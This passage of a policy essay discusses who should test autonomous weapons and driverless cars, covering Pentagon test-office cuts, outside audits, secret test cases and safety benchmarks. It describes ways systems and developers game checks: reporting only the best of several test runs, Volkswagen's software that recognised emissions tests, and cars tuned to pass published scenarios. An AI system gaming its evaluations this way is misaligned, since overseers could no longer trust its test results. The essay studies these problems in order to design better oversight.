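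The House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a "test and evaluation repository". In explaining an earlier draft, the House Armed Services Committee describes the repository as a list of places where the armed forces can test weapons. It has nothing to do with incidents, despite the similar name.

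### Cutting the office that checks the tests

Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office in 1983 so that somebody other than the people buying a weapon would judge whether it works. The armed services run most of the tests. The office approves the test plans for major programmes, analyses the results and reports to the defence secretary and Congress.

The Senate committee's proposed rules would give this office more work by making it responsible for autonomous weapons however the armed forces bought them. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. If its capacity fell in line with its budget, the office could properly examine only a third as many weapons a year as it can now.

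In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, saying a review had found redundant functions. The argument has some merit, because each service has its own testers and a second layer of checks takes time. But those testers work for the organisation that wants the weapon. Congress could still maintain the office's funding, which it decides in a separate spending bill.

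The Senate committee also proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, whose duties would include using them in operations. PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, an automated summary of the committee's bill, says the head of this command would be the main authority for testing such systems in operational conditions. If so, the officer who needs the weapons would also decide whether they had passed, which would make a well-funded outside office more important.

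### Developers and outside testers

Developers are usually the best people to find out why a machine fails. They have the sensor data, the training data and the source code, and can rerun an incident the same day. Waymo's engineers could trace the school-bus fault to one software release, which the school district could not have done from its bus-camera footage.

Developers also gain from an early release, and they can influence a result without lying. Suppose a weapon makes mistaken attacks at exactly the maximum permitted rate, so it has a 5 percent chance of passing a test. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the best result, that chance rises to 23 percent. Requiring developers to register every test before they run it would prevent this, even if they still did all the testing.

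An outside tester has less reason than the manufacturer to want a machine to pass, but may not have enough access to learn much. The Michigan team's proposed third-party test protects trade secrets. It can show that a car hits pedestrians but not why. Outside testers can also be biased, because a company that chooses and pays its own assessor can replace a strict one with a lenient one next time.

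Another problem with published tests is that a machine can be fitted to them and still perform badly elsewhere. In 2015, Volkswagen's diesel cars were found to have software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. Outside researchers had exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. A driverless car can get a misleading score without any deliberate trick. If its developers keep adjusting it until it passes 200 published scenarios, it may still fail when a pedestrian starts two metres further to the left than in the test.

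Testers can publish the kinds of situation they test and keep the exact distances, speeds and objects secret. A car that passes 99 percent of the published cases but only 80 percent of the secret ones is probably tuned to the published ones. Developers learn something about the secret cases from each failure, so testers have to keep making new ones.

It seems better for the developer and an outside tester to share the work than for either to do all of it. The developer could run all the simulations and hand over every record, and the outside tester could repeat a random sample. If the developer had misreported 5 percent of the runs, repeating 60 would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one misreported run. A small agency could afford these repeat runs, as long as the law entitles it to the records and the software.

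### Average driver, careful driver or no foreseeable harm

Whoever runs the tests needs a pass mark. The average human driver's record is the easiest one to measure, since police records and official mileage figures already exist. But that average includes drunk drivers, and a vehicle could beat it overall and still drive badly near schools.

The draft UN regulation and the British act both use a careful and competent driver as the benchmark instead. This is closer to what people expect of a professional driver, but, as Waymo has pointed out, nobody can calculate how often such drivers crash. The UN draft also requires a system to be free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

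The choice of benchmark matters most for cars that are only a little better than average. Suppose careful drivers cause half as many injury crashes per mile as average drivers. Waymo's cars, with 82 percent fewer such crashes than average, would easily beat both. If a new company's cars had 20 percent fewer, they would beat the average driver but not the careful one. A stricter benchmark also takes longer to test. If careful drivers also caused half as many deaths per mile, a maker would need about 550 million death-free miles to show that its cars were as safe as careful drivers, compared with 275 million for average drivers.

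Regulators are therefore likely to compare a car with a model of a careful driver in staged situations, as Waymo does. To answer Koopman's objection, they would also have to decide how fast that driver would have been going when the danger appeared.

The strictest standard is that the machine should cause no foreseeable harm. No useful car could meet this literally, since anyone can foresee that a car doing 25 mph will hit a person who steps out 3 metres ahead. An earlier UN regulation, for cars that keep their own lane on motorways, forbids only collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A foreseeability standard works well for specific faults. For example, once Waymo knew that its cars were passing stopped school buses, a good average safety record did not excuse leaving the fault in place. The standard does not work as an overall measure of safety, because it gives no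 guidance on harm that nobody foresaw.

A regulator can combine these standards, for example by requiring a fleet to be safer than a careful driver overall and to have no known, fixable fault that endangers children. The Tesla petition would then matter even if the robotaxis had an excellent crash record.

The Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) also proposes a human comparison for weapons. Operators would need a manual override until AI weapons reach a reliability "comparable to manned systems". Nobody can apply this standard yet, because armies do not know how often soldiers attack the wrong person.

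Testers could compare soldiers with the weapon in staged encounters by showing both the same scenes, with the same images and time limits. If soldiers attacked two civilians in every 1,000 and the weapon attacked one, testers would need about 18,500 encounters for the soldiers and as many for the weapon to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at 95 percent confidence. With 100 soldiers, each would face 185 scenes. The soldiers would know that nobody could die, so their error rate in combat might be quite different.
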